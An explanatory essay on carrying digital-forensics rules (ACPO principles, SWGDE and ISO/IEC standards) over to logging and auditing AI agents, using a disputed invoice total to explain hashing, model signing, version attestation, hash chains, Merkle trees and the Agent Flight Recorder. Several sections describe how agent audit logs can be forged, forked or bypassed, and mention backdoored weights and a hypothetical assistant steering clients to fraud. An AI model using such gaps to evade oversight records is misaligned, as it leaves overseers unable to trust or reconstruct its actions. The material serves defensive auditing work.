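# Digital forensics as a model for logging and auditing the work of AI tools and agents

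## What forensic rules require, and what an AI transformation is

Digital forensics is the recovery, preservation and analysis of data from computers, phones, cameras and networks, usually so that a court or a disciplinary panel can rely on it. *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics* (2019) uses Palmer's 2001 definition, which covers the work from preserving data to presenting it and gives as one purpose "the reconstruction of events found to be criminal". Data is easy to alter, often without a visible mark, so an examiner keeps the original untouched, works on a copy and documents each step. An outsider, quite possibly one working for the other side, should then be able to repeat the steps and get the same answer.

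Artificial intelligence makes that expectation harder to meet in two settings. Investigators have begun to use AI models on evidence, to sharpen pictures, sort messages or extract figures from documents. Companies also run AI systems that edit files and send emails with little supervision, and when something goes wrong, somebody has to work out what happened. In both settings, the software may give different outputs when run again on the same input. Whether rules written for disk copies and photo filters can govern such software depends largely on what each rule requires, which varies.

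### The police principles

The best-known rules are British. According to SCL's *Computer forensics and the ACPO guide*, a history from the Society for Computers and Law, a group of forensic specialists submitted the first draft on 20 March 1998 to the Association of Chief Police Officers (ACPO), which then represented senior officers in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. ACPO issued the fifth version in March 2012. In it Williams (2012), in *ACPO Good Practice Guide for Digital Evidence*, sets out four principles:

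1. Nobody working for law enforcement should change data that a court may later rely on.
2. Anyone who has to open the original data must be competent to do so, and must be able to explain in evidence why it was relevant and what effect it had.
3. Investigators should create and preserve an "audit trail or other record of all processes applied to digital evidence". A third party, independent of them, "should be able to examine those processes and achieve the same result".
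4. Overall responsibility for keeping to the law and to these principles lies with whoever runs the investigation.

The first principle is easy to break by accident. Operating systems alter files by themselves, often without the user noticing. Colin Smith, a forensic examiner writing for barristers in *Counsel* magazine, has seen cases where police seized a laptop and had "a quick look" before bagging it, which left file-access times later than the seizure. Sometimes the examiner has to switch the computer on because there is no other way past the drive's encryption. The second principle covers such cases. Otherwise, the examiner does all the processing on a duplicate, called a working copy. Williams tells investigators to copy the device wherever that is practicable and proportionate, and a hash (a short value computed from the data) shows whether the copy matches the original.

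The third principle matters most for AI, and Smith describes how the defence tests it. The defence obtains the first examiner's working notes, and an independent expert follows them step by step. If the expert reaches a different conclusion, counsel should ask why, since the weakness may lie in the examiner or in the evidence. Smith says this happens less often than it should. The notes tend to stay in the unused material, and he has spent most of his time in court explaining basics such as what a hard drive is.

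Smith compares conclusions, but the word in the principle is "result". This difference hardly mattered for most of what examiners did in 2012. For example, searching a disk copy for a given phrase returns the same files every time, which leads to the same conclusion unless examiners dispute what the files mean. The difference starts to matter when the output can vary slightly while the conclusion stays the same.

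The National Police Chiefs' Council has replaced ACPO, but the catalogue entry for ACPO's guide (ACPO, 2012) still lists it as live, with a note that the National Standards Assurance Board reviewed it in March 2021 and found it dated but still relevant. Neale, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *The case for Zero Trust Digital Forensics*, count it among the most widely acknowledged methodologies in the UK. Horsman, in *ACPO principles for digital evidence*, questions whether the four principles can still be wholly valid when technology has changed and nobody has evaluated them regularly.

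### Processed images and "comparable information"

Some evidence is of little use until an examiner changes it, such as a dark frame from a security camera that may show nothing until someone brightens it. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), an American body that writes guidance for forensic examiners, first drafted its *Image Processing Guidelines* in September 2015. The guidelines accept a processed image on four conditions. The examiner preserves the original and works on a copy. The examiner also documents the work well enough for a comparably trained person to understand the steps and techniques, and to "extract comparable information from the image". Whoever presents the result presents it as a processed image. The examiner also follows the rest of the guidelines, which include cautions for particular filters, such as a warning that heavy sharpening can bring up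 noise along with the detail.

SWGDE's "comparable information" is a weaker requirement than an identical result. Suppose two examiners sharpen the same frame to read a number plate, and one uses a slightly stronger filter. Their files differ in almost every pixel, so the hashes do not match. If both examiners can read the same seven characters, they have met SWGDE's condition, but they would fail ACPO's if "same result" meant the same file.

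It would be a mistake to rely too heavily on the word "comparable", because SWGDE also describes the purpose of processing as changing images "in a controlled, predictable, and repeatable manner" and lists repeatability among the legal questions about software. Its guidelines deal with filters and compression, where "comparable" allows for differences between examiners or programs. They also warn that no restoration technique can replace information that has been totally lost. A generative model, which produces new content from patterns in its training data, can fill such a gap with something plausible. Two runs of the model might then produce the same plate number even though the camera never captured it, and the two images would be comparable with each other but not faithful to the scene.

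### Auditability, repeatability, reproducibility, justifiability

ISO/IEC 27037, *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012), is the international standard for the early handling of digital evidence. Together, its four requirements cover much the same ground as ACPO's third principle. Two of them, auditability and justifiability, concern the examiner's documentation and choices. In *Elevating digital forensics*, Ryan Parthemore, a former police examiner who now works for the tool vendor Cellebrite, explains auditability as thoroughly documenting all actions, methods and tools so that someone can audit them. He describes justifiability as the ability to explain and defend those actions and methods.

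The other two, repeatability and reproducibility, concern results. ISO/IEC define repeatability as getting the same test results in the same testing environment, meaning the same computer, hard drive and mode of operation. Reproducibility is getting the same results in a different environment, where the computer, the drive or the operator has changed. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) recommends a stricter wording from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, under which repeatability also requires the same method, the same laboratory and only a short time between tests. The time condition matters for AI because a company that hosts a model can replace it between tests.

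Work can be repeatable without being reproducible. For example, an examiner runs a browser-history tool on a working copy and finds 12 visits to a web page. She runs it again and finds 12 again, so her work is repeatable. A colleague in another laboratory then runs his own tool on the same copy and finds 3, so her work is not reproducible. She could not have discovered this by rerunning her own tool. *Towards Increasing Trust In Expert Evidence Derived From Malware Forensic Tools* (2020) notes a similar discrepancy between two internet-history tools behind the expert testimony at the 2011 trial of Casey Anthony in Florida.

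Even if the two tools had agreed, both could have been wrong in the same way. Repeating an analysis also cannot reveal a fault that was in the data before the examiner arrived. Neale and colleagues cite Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, whose data led to the prosecution of many sub-postmasters for theft and false accounting in one of the country's largest miscarriages of justice. An examiner who copied a faulty Horizon balance perfectly and added it up ten times would have got the same wrong figure each time. This is why *Standards and best practices for digital forensics*, a teaching module from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, treats accuracy as a separate requirement. Empirical testing has to show that a tool gives correct results, and the results must also be repeatable and reproducible. The module also warns that experts may be unable to explain how an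 AI system arrived at its results, which is a problem of justifiability.

Evidence that fails on these points is not necessarily worthless. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* says that evidence loses considerable value when technical circumstances rule out repeatability or reproducibility. This leaves room for AI output that an examiner can check by other means.

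ISO/IEC 27037 stops before analysis begins, and pulling figures out of documents is analysis. ISO/IEC 27042, *Guidelines for the analysis and interpretation of digital evidence* (2015), is more relevant. Under it, investigators record enough about their analytical process for others to scrutinise it independently. Neither standard is binding by itself. *An Empirical Assessment of Digital Forensic Process Reliability* (Morić, Dakić and Ogrizek Biškupić, 2026) notes that such standards are often voluntary until national rules, accreditation or a contract makes them compulsory. The paper studied three investigations that applied 27037 together with a companion standard on validating methods. In the one that went to court, documentation became 18% more complete and the court admitted all the digital evidence, compared with a usual rate of 82% at that institution. One case compared with an average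 is weak evidence of a benefit, but it shows that investigators can work this way in practice.

### What a model does to its input

An AI transformation is any step in which a model produces new material from what a person or program gives it, such as a sharper image, a draft report or a column of figures. A brightness filter also transforms its input, but it uses a fixed formula, so anyone can apply it to the working copy and get the same pixels if the notes give the software version and setting. A note that the examiner "asked the model for the amounts" gives much less of the information needed to repeat the step.

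A language model is an AI that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model computes a probability for every possible next token based on its context window, which is all the text and other data it has been given. The surrounding software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text, and the process repeats. A number called the seed fixes the sequence of random choices.

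Small uncertainties add up over a long job. Suppose a model reads 200 documents, each with one smudged digit, and assigns 99% to one reading of the digit and 1% to another. If the draws are independent, two runs agree on a given document with probability 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802, and on all 200 with probability 0.9802²⁰⁰, or about 0.018. So fewer than 2% of pairs of runs would produce identical tables, even though each table would contain only about two of the unlikely readings. Real documents are mostly cleaner than that. The operator can also remove the random draw by having the software take the most probable token every time, though the output can still vary for server-related reasons. This doesn't improve accuracy, because if the 99% reading of a digit is wrong, the model will now get it wrong on every run.

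An agent is an AI model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, other software carries it out, the result goes back into the context window, and the model chooses again. Each request for an action is a tool call, such as a command, a search or a file edit. Because each step depends on earlier results, one odd result early on can change everything the agent does afterwards.

### Two hundred invoices

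Suppose a building firm has 200 scanned invoices for work that its client has agreed to pay for. An employee tells an agent to enter each amount in a spreadsheet and email the total to the client. If the agent handles the invoices one at a time, it makes 401 tool calls: 200 to open the scans, 200 to fill in the rows and one to send the email. The agent reports £418,260 and the client pays. Months later the client's bookkeeper adds up the invoices by hand and gets £412,860, so the client demands £5,400 back.

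The size of the gap doesn't show what caused it. The agent may have misread £1,740 as £7,140. It may have entered an invoice for £5,400 twice, perhaps because a tool call seemed to fail and it tried again. Somebody may have edited the spreadsheet before the email went out. Or the bookkeeper may have skipped an invoice, in which case £418,260 was correct.

Part of this dispute is about AI used to process evidence. In *Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe models that go through emails, chat logs and financial records for investigators. They expect these models to save a lot of time and reduce human error, but list invented output, bias and poor interpretability among the limitations. The forensic rules apply to this use almost as written, because the scans still exist. Anyone who distrusts the spreadsheet can reread the invoices, with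 or without a model.

The rest of the dispute is about what the agent did, and nobody can repeat that because the email has already been sent. An examiner has to reconstruct the run from the event log, the ordered record of the agent's inputs, tool calls, results and approvals, if the firm kept one. Police who seize a laptop can copy whatever it holds, and ISO/IEC describes the activities in its 27037 standard as essentially reactive in this way. It contrasts them with "forensic readiness", which means preparing before an incident so that usable evidence will exist. Agents need forensic readiness because the contents of the context window when the agent filled row 137 may be lost once the run ends, unless somebody arranged beforehand to save them.

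A log alone does not make an agent auditable. *Auditable Agents* (2026) divides auditability into five dimensions, any of which can fail while the others hold. A log may contain every action without showing which were retries, and in the invoice dispute that would hide the double entry the examiner is looking for. Another log may look complete but prove little because someone could have altered it afterwards. For accountability, the paper requires that an auditor be able to determine from the log alone whether the agent complied with each relevant policy, and to trace the chain of responsibility for each violation. No existing approach it examined covered all five dimensions.

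That chain has to end with people. ACPO's fourth principle depends on a person being in charge, and SWGDE expects testimony about a processed image to come from the person who processed it or from someone else who knows the technique. No person read these 200 scans, and the employee who gave the instruction may know nothing about how the model works. So for each forensic requirement, we need to ask what an independent examiner could now establish about the £418,260 if the firm had met that requirement on the day of the run, and what would remain unresolved.

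## Hash verification of files, models and logs

Proof that a file has not changed is the easiest forensic requirement to carry over to AI, because a model's output is still a file. Examiners get that proof from a hash function, which turns any amount of data, from one character to a whole drive, into a value of fixed length. SHA-256, for example, always gives 256 bits, which software usually displays as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same data always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change gives an unrelated one. The SHA-256 hash of the character "1" begins 6b86b273, and the hash of "2" begins d4735e3a.

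### Hashing a disk image

SWGDE's *Data Integrity Within Computer Forensics* (2006) describes up to three rounds of hashing. The examiner hashes the original data while making the disk image, a bit-for-bit copy of the drive, and then hashes the finished image before analysing it. The two values should match. After the analysis, the examiner can hash the image again to show that the analysis did not change it. An expert for the other side can do the same months later, and if the value still matches, both experts have the same data.

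The hash of a whole drive also covers housekeeping data such as file-access times. The "quick look" that Smith describes would therefore change the drive's hash even if the hash of every document on it stayed the same.

A match shows that the data is the same as when somebody first hashed it. Different files are very unlikely to share a hash by accident. Among N files with n-bit hashes, the probability that at least two do is roughly N²/2ⁿ⁺¹. For a billion files hashed with MD5, an older function that produces 128-bit hashes, that is about 1.5 × 10⁻²¹.

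SWGDE's *Position on the Use of MD5 and SHA1 Hash Algorithms* (2019) points out that the protection starts only when the examiner makes the hash, and that it depends on storing the hash securely. A match does not show whether the file was changed before the hash was made, and anyone who can replace both the file and the recorded hash can make them match. SWGDE therefore recommends hashing as early as possible during collection.

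A hash match also doesn't show that the content is true or was processed properly. Horizon's faulty balances would have passed every hash check, and so would a number plate that a generative model had made up.

### MD5 and SHA-1

Cryptographers have broken MD5 and its successor SHA-1 by constructing two different files with the same hash, which is called a collision. The first practical collision attack on MD5 dates from 2004, and the first successful one on SHA-1 from 2017. Nobody has shown how to build a different file that matches the hash of an existing one, which is harder. SWGDE calls a hash function's resistance to this second kind of attack "preimage resistance".

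Altering stored evidence without changing its hash is harder than creating two files with the same hash. SWGDE therefore still accepts MD5 and SHA-1 for finding known files on a drive, and for checking integrity if the examiner stores the hash securely or records it in the examination notes. It accepts only the newer SHA-2 and SHA-3 families for digital signatures and for proving what a file is without anyone looking at it. It advises everyone to move to those families anyway. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier called the draft of this position "technically correct" in *MD5 and SHA-1 Still Used in 2018* (Schneier on Security, 2018). The position is still in SWGDE's list of *Positions and Considerations*.

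MD5 may be tolerable for a seized laptop when the person who might cheat did not create the files. Logs of AI agents are different, because the company with an interest in the outcome often runs the software that writes them. It could prepare two versions of an entry with the same MD5 hash, one reading £7,140 and the other £1,740, give the hash to a neutral party and decide later which version to produce. This requires only a collision, so a log should use SHA-2 or SHA-3.

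### Inputs and outputs

In the invoice dispute, the building firm could have hashed the 200 scans before the agent opened them. It could then have hashed the spreadsheet twice, once when the agent filled the last row and once just before the email went out. Matching spreadsheet hashes would show that nobody edited the figures in between, which would rule out one of the four possible explanations. If the client's copies of the scans had the same hashes as the firm's, that would show that both sides had the same invoices.

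Hashes are much less useful for comparing one run with another. Suppose an expert has the model read the invoices again, and the new table gives the total as £418260 instead of £418,260. The two files will have unrelated hashes, just as they would if the new total were £412,860. Comparing hashes can't distinguish a missing comma from a £5,400 error, so it can test only the strictest reading of ACPO's "same result", in which both runs must produce identical files.

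The expert can reduce the problem by agreeing a format first. A program converts every amount to pence, removes the punctuation, sorts the rows by invoice number and hashes each row separately, so a mismatch identifies a particular invoice. Somebody still has to check that invoice to decide who is right. An examiner who has both tables could compare the amounts directly, so row hashes are mainly useful when one side won't show its table to the other.

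### Signing a model's weights

An examiner investigating why the agent read £1,740 as £7,140 needs to know which model the agent was using. A model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the numbers set during training. The weights are stored in ordinary files, so anyone who has them can hash them like a disk image.

The holder can also sign the hashes. A digital signature is a value that only the owner of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with a matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which the publisher lists every file of the model with its hash and signs the whole list. A user can then check that the model came from that publisher and that nobody has altered it since. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the signing project Sigstore, also proposes storing each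 signature in a public log, so that a company can notice if a rogue insider signs a model in its name.

Model signing and signature checks are only partly adopted. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but enforcing signature checks when a server downloads a model is still manual.

A larger gap exists between the model the developer signs and the one people run. Many users run a quantized version, which stores each weight in fewer bits (often about four) so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Usually someone other than the developer makes it. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined whether an outsider could use published information to rebuild, bit for bit, the model files in the 200 most-downloaded repositories for GGUF, a common format for quantized models. Two repositories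 had no weight file. None of the other 198 recorded enough information, partly because GGUF has no field for the software environment used to build the file.

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild files from four of the repositories. With only the published information, they could not reproduce any of the files in the most popular 4-bit format. They then added two missing details: a compiler setting that affects how the computer rounds numbers and, for some models, the exact recipe for each part of the model. With these, seven of eight files matched bit for bit on ordinary PC processors. The obstacle was therefore mostly poor notes, a problem that ACPO's third principle was written to address.

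The publisher of the quantized file could also sign it, but the signature would show only who made the file. Liu and Tsai note that someone who slipped a backdoor into the weights could also produce a valid signature. Rebuilding the file from the full-precision weights would expose such a backdoor, but it would not help if those weights were already malicious.

### Model version attestation

The building firm probably has no weights to hash, because most companies use the strongest models over the internet. They send a request and get back text with a version name. The provider supplies that name, and the customer can't check it.

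Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, identify model version attestation as a missing capability. They define it as a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and what produced it: the model version, its configuration, the documents the system had retrieved and the serving context. In their running example, a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. An outside regulator can preserve only transcripts and version names, and later learns that the provider has updated the model. In the invoice case, if the client's expert sends scan 88 to a model with the same name in November and it reads £1,740 correctly, she learns little about what the model did in March, because it may have changed since.

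Some sellers give false names for the models they serve. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) cites an audit of "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. The audit identified 17 such services, which appeared in 187 research papers, and 45.83% of the endpoints it evaluated failed a check of the model's identity. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes one reseller that charged the official price for GPT-5 while its answers had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a cheap open model. The fingerprint is inferred from the answers, so it can be wrong. These findings concern resellers and are not evidence that the original developers do the same.

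Customers are unlikely to detect a subtle model substitution from the text alone. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish full models' output from that of their quantized versions. The classifiers scored between 48.7% and 51.7%; guessing would score 50%. A statistical comparison of many outputs worked better on larger models, but it fell to chance level when the quantized version supplied only a fifth of the answers. The strongest software method was comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each token, but this requires a trusted copy of the model, which a customer of a proprietary service doesn't have.

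Cai and colleagues see more promise in hardware. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a processor that isolates a program even from the machine's operating system. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains how an outsider can identify the program inside. The platform hashes the program as it loads and signs a statement containing the hash with a key rooted in the hardware. The outsider checks the signature and compares the hash with the one she expects. This check doesn't show that the program is harmless, so she also needs public source code from which somebody can rebuild it exactly.

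Hashing can verify the model as well as the program. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a server whose software is open source but whose weights stay secret. The server hashes the weights it has loaded and includes the hash in the signed evidence, so anyone who trusts the server's code can trust the hash without seeing the weights. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) also links the hash to individual answers. Its system hashes the weights once at startup, then for each answer signs a statement tying together the model, inputs, fixed instructions and output.

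With such statements for March and November, the client's expert could see whether the two runs used the same weights. She could not rerun the March model if the provider had deleted it, and she would still have to check £7,140 against the scan. The weights are also only one part of Dehghantanha and Homayoun's definition. An agent that looked up a supplier's price list during the run may have depended on that list as much as on the model.

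Running a model in an enclave slows it only modestly. When Cai and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model, the enclave cut throughput by about 15% for a single request but by under 3% with 64 requests at once. They named adoption as the main barrier, since providers have to install the hardware, offer the signed statements and make the software open to inspection. The components exist, but customers who have only an ordinary version name have no attestation.

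AEX is a simpler scheme that ordinary services could add. The provider, or another trusted issuer, signs a statement linking the hash of a request to the hash of the response. Guan says explicitly that this does not prove which weights ran. The building firm could still use it to show that the provider returned £7,140 for scan 88 and that nobody at the firm invented the answer afterwards.

### Chaining the log

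An event log is a file too, and the firm could hash it when the run ended. But that would leave the log unprotected during the run, and a later mismatch would not show which of the entries had changed. A hash chain deals with both problems by putting into each entry the hash of the entry before it. If pᵢ is the content of entry i and H is the hash function, then

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, pᵢ)

and entry i + 1 contains hᵢ. Since h₄ depends on h₃, which depends on h₂ and so on, the latest hash depends on everything in the log.

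A toy hash makes this easy to check by hand. Each hash is the remainder when 10 times the previous hash, plus the amount in pounds, is divided by 97. The first entry uses 0 as its previous hash. The four entries below are from the invoice run, in which the agent wrote amounts into four rows. The last column shows the result after somebody changed the second amount from £7,140 to £1,740 and recalculated everything after it.

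| Entry | Amount | Previous hash it contains | Its own hash | Its own hash after the forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1,200 | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | £7,140 | 36 | 31 | 63 |
| 3 | £860 | 31 | 6 | 35 |
| 4 | £2,300 | 6 | 32 | 31 |

The company that sold the firm its agent might want to make this change because it would look as if the agent had read the invoice correctly and an employee had later introduced the error into the spreadsheet. If the forger changes only entry 2, its hash becomes 63 while entry 3 still contains 31, and any examiner who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch. A more careful forger also writes 63 into entry 3 and 35 into entry 4. The chain is then consistent, and the only remaining sign of the change is that the final hash is 31 instead of 32, which nobody will notice unless someone kept a copy of the original hash where the forger couldn't reach it.

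No later entry contains the last entry's hash, so a forger can change the £2,300 in that entry to any other amount without breaking the chain.

(The toy hash is hopeless as security. An entry of £7,043 in row 2 would also give 31, and the forger could use it without touching anything else. Nobody knows how to find such a substitute for SHA-256.)

### Merkle trees and anchoring

To check entry 2 against the final hash, an examiner needs every later entry. That is awkward if the log is long or the other entries concern other customers. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one value, the root, is left.

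The same toy rule can combine the four original hashes, 36, 31, 6 and 32, in pairs. Each result is the remainder when 10 times the left number plus the right number is divided by 97. The first pair gives 3 and the second gives 92. Combining 3 with 92 gives the root, 25.

To prove that entry 2 belongs to this log, the firm shows the client the entry and two other numbers, 36 and 92. The client hashes the entry to get 31, combines 36 with 31 to get 3, and combines 3 with 92 to get 25. If the firm shows a forged entry for £1,740, the client gets 63, then 35, then 54, which doesn't match 25.

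Each level of the tree has half as many values as the level below, and a proof contains one value per level, so a proof for a log of N entries needs log₂ N values, rounded up. Four entries need two values. The invoice run had 401 tool calls, which is between 2⁸ = 256 and 2⁹ = 512, so a proof takes nine SHA-256 hashes, or 288 bytes. A log with a million entries would need only 20 hashes.

All this assumes that the client already has the genuine root. Anchoring means depositing the root where nobody who could rewrite the log can alter it. The firm can send the root to a timestamping authority, which signs it together with the time, or enter it in a public log or a blockchain. In the invoice case, the agent could have included the root for the 400 earlier tool calls in its email to the client with the total, and the client would have had the root from the start.

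### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combined these techniques in a working prototype for agents. The software intercepts each tool call and writes an event with eight parts, from the proposed action to its effects. It converts the event into a standard sequence of bytes, since two programs that order the fields differently would otherwise get different hashes for the same event. It then adds the event to a hash chain. In the main configuration, every 100 events form an epoch with its own Merkle tree. The recorder hashes that tree's root M together with the previous epoch's result:

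Rₜ = H(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁)

The only data the recorder anchors on a public blockchain are the 32-byte value Rₜ and a pointer to the previous value. Because of this pointer, deleting a whole epoch leaves a visible gap. The events stay private, and the operator can give an auditor the keys to particular ones.

The main tests used simulated agents making up to 10,000 tool calls of eight types, with 30 runs per configuration for the speed measurements. The full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. The abstract describes these figures as additions to plain logging, but the detailed results give them as totals. Plain logging took 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the system actually added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Roughly one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because the recorder was closing an epoch and signing the transaction for the blockchain. Bindschaedler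 and colleagues also replayed 38 events from a real coding agent and found that the system added a median of about 14 microseconds. At the simulated median speed, recording the 401 invoice calls would take about 19 milliseconds and 205 kilobytes, so time and storage are not good reasons to leave the protection out.

The tampering tests targeted ten positions in a 10,000-event log, including the last two. The percentages show how often each configuration detected the attack.

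| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forking the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain's 90% represents nine positions out of ten. It missed the final event, as in the toy example. Forking means keeping two versions of the log that share a beginning and showing them to different people. Each version is consistent by itself, so only an outside anchor reveals the fork.

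These percentages describe logical properties more than the chance of catching a skilled attacker. The 90% and 100% for unanchored logs assume that the forger does not change the stored hashes. A forger who controls the machine could rebuild the chain and the tree, and then only an anchor or a copy held elsewhere would reveal the forgery.

The recorder also made searching easier. In one simulated incident, a text search of the plain log for a particular safety check returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the structured fields returned just the correct one. The researchers wrote the incidents and queries themselves. They also compared the recorder with a bare log, and a mature commercial logging system might do better than that baseline.

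Anchoring 100,000 events in 100-event epochs would cost $2.30 on a secondary network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These estimates combine computation measured on a test network with assumed prices. The invoice run would fill four epochs and start a fifth, so it would need five anchors, which would cost about one cent on the secondary network and $34 on Ethereum. Shorter epochs leave less time for undetected changes but need more anchors. At one event per second, a 100-event epoch leaves up to 100 seconds of events without an anchor. Cutting that to 10 seconds would raise the cost of anchoring 100,000 events on the secondary network to $22.95.

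Paying for a blockchain makes sense mainly when the parties have not already agreed on someone to trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a timestamping authority or a shared public log may be cheaper and simpler for two companies with an agreed auditor, but they did not test those alternatives against their own system.

### What a sound chain can leave out

An intact log can still be incomplete. If the agent sends an email through a route that the recorder doesn't cover, the log has no event for it, and the hashes of the remaining events still match. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Their recorder can reveal a missing epoch, but not an event that never reached it. They suggest that an enclave could help, because outsiders could then verify that the program passing on the agent's tool calls was an unmodified version with recording built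 in. They leave this to future work, and it would make bypassing the recorder harder but still possible.

The recorder also can't guarantee that entries written after an attacker takes over the machine are true. The attacker can send it false events, which it will chain and anchor just like true ones. Frequent anchoring protects the history from before the break-in, provided the operator does it. An operator who expects trouble could delay an anchor, and an outsider would notice only by watching the schedule.

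The anchor also cannot help reconstruct events if the log is lost. Its 32 bytes prove that a log existed, but nobody can recover details such as an invoice amount from them.

Suppose the firm's recorder worked properly and the log shows two £5,400 entries for the same invoice. The chain and the anchor give the examiner good reason to believe that both entries date from the run and that nobody inserted one later to explain the gap. The examiner would need other details from the recorder to tell whether the second entry was a mistaken retry.

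### The IETF draft

If every vendor chains its logs differently, examiners need a different program to check each vendor's logs. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. Software puts each complete record into a standard form and computes its SHA-256 hash, which is stored in the next record. A verifier recalculates every hash, checks that the timestamps never go backwards and flags the log as tampered with at the first mismatch. The closing record contains a single hash computed from all the earlier ones, and Sharif recommends storing that hash in a separate system. Signatures and outside timestamps are optional.

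For privacy, the draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the records and stores their hashes instead. An examiner who has a spreadsheet entry for £7,140 could confirm that it matches the record, but could not read the amount from the log alone, so the firm would have to keep the content elsewhere. Hashing also gives weaker privacy for short, predictable data. If the hashed content is a known row number and an amount of up to £10,000, there are only a million possibilities in pence, and a laptop can try them all in seconds.

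Deletion is also awkward, because European data protection law may oblige a company to erase a record, which would break the chain. The draft replaces the record with a "tombstone" that keeps the original hash, and has verifiers accept the break. A company that wanted to hide an embarrassing entry could do the same and give a legal reason. An examiner would see that a record was missing, and should ask for evidence of the erasure request.

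The draft also has an optional field for the model's name, but the operator fills it in, so it does not verify which model version ran. A separate draft by Sharif covers model version attestation and proposes signing weights, linking keys to particular running models and signing each output.

*Agent Audit Trail* is far from being a standard. The IETF's tracker lists the March 2026 version by Sharif as an individual submission without the backing of a working group. Bindschaedler and colleagues criticise that version for having no Merkle trees, no blockchain anchoring, no way to disclose single events and no evaluation. The second version, dated 19 August 2026, adds optional outside timestamps and requires each record to show whether the software wrote it before or after the action, but it still has no Merkle trees. Two other IETF drafts partly overlap with Sharif's. One concentrates on recording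 who delegated what to which agent, and the other gives the records to an independent custodian, who checks the hash chain and looks for gaps in the sequence. Sharif's August version expires on 19 February 2027, and its front page states that it should be cited only as "work in progress".

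## What the record must contain

Hashes can show whether anyone altered a log, but they can't fill in details that nobody recorded. Forensic examiners have the same problem with their notes, and those who work on images have written rules about how much detail to include.

### An examiner's notes

SWGIT (2016), the collected guidelines of the Scientific Working Group on Imaging Technology, includes a section from January 2010 on documenting image enhancement. The FBI set up the group in 1997 and it closed in 2015, but SWGDE still refers examiners to this section for how to document their processing. How much examiners must write down depends on what the image is for and how hard the change would be to work out afterwards.

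Some images, such as mug shots and general crime scene photographs, serve only as a visual record. SWGIT called these Category One, and SWGDE now calls them documentation images. For these, the laboratory needs a standard procedure that describes its usual enhancements, but it doesn't need notes on each image. Category Two images, such as fingerprints, are those that an expert analyses. For each one, the examiner records the techniques she used and their order.

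Recording the settings matters more for advanced techniques than for basic ones. SWGIT considers brightness adjustment and cropping basic, because a trained professional could compare the two versions of the picture and get a similar result without the settings. That is much harder with advanced techniques such as noise reduction or frame averaging, so the notes have to identify the software or technique and give the settings. One of SWGIT's sample notes, for a sharpening filter, gives the software and its version, a strength of 100%, a distance of 1.5 pixels and a threshold of three levels. SWGIT discourages recording the change in every pixel, which would add nothing to the analysis.

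SWGIT does not say when the examiner should write this down, but its reasoning favours doing it at the time. If an outsider can't work out the settings from the two pictures, the examiner probably can't either six months later. A picture's purpose can also change. A Category One image becomes Category Two as soon as somebody wants an expert to analyse it, but the expert can then go back to the preserved original and start again with full notes. An agent's run can't be redone this way, so the operator has to log even a routine job in as much detail as a dispute would require.

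One of SWGIT's exemptions is dangerous when applied to AI. Examiners need not document experiments that do not contribute to the final image, and SWGIT tells them to discard the test prints. This is reasonable for filters, because an abandoned experiment on a working copy has no other effect. But an agent's abandoned attempt might be why a total is wrong, for example if a mistaken retry entered £5,400 twice. The exemption is also unsafe when an examiner uses a generative model on evidence. If she runs the model five times on a blurred number plate, gets three different numbers and keeps only one, she discards the best evidence that the result is unreliable.

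### Eight fields for each action

The Agent Flight Recorder, built by Bindschaedler and colleagues, records eight fields for each action. The table defines each field and fills it in for one action from the invoice run, using invented details. The example assumes that the agent opens each scan and then fills in its row, so call 175 opens scan 88 and call 176 writes the amount.

| Field | What it records | Entry for call 176 |
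|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments that the model proposed | Write 7140.00 in cell C88 of the invoice spreadsheet |
| Policy evaluation | Automatic checks on the action, their verdicts and the version of the policy | "Single amount under £10,000", version 4: allow |
| Human approval | Who approved the action, when, and what the approver saw | None requested |
| Execution | The exact command that the software sent | Set cell C88 in march.xlsx to 7140.00 |
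| Effects | What changed, or what error came back | C88 changed from empty to 7140.00; no error |
| Context provenance | Documents and earlier tool results behind the action, with hashes of the documents, and whether this was a test or live system | Scan 88, SHA-256 beginning 9c41e07b; result of call 175; live system |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent program, its tools and any add-ons | Agent program, 52d8a6f0; spreadsheet tool, e17b3c94; no add-ons |
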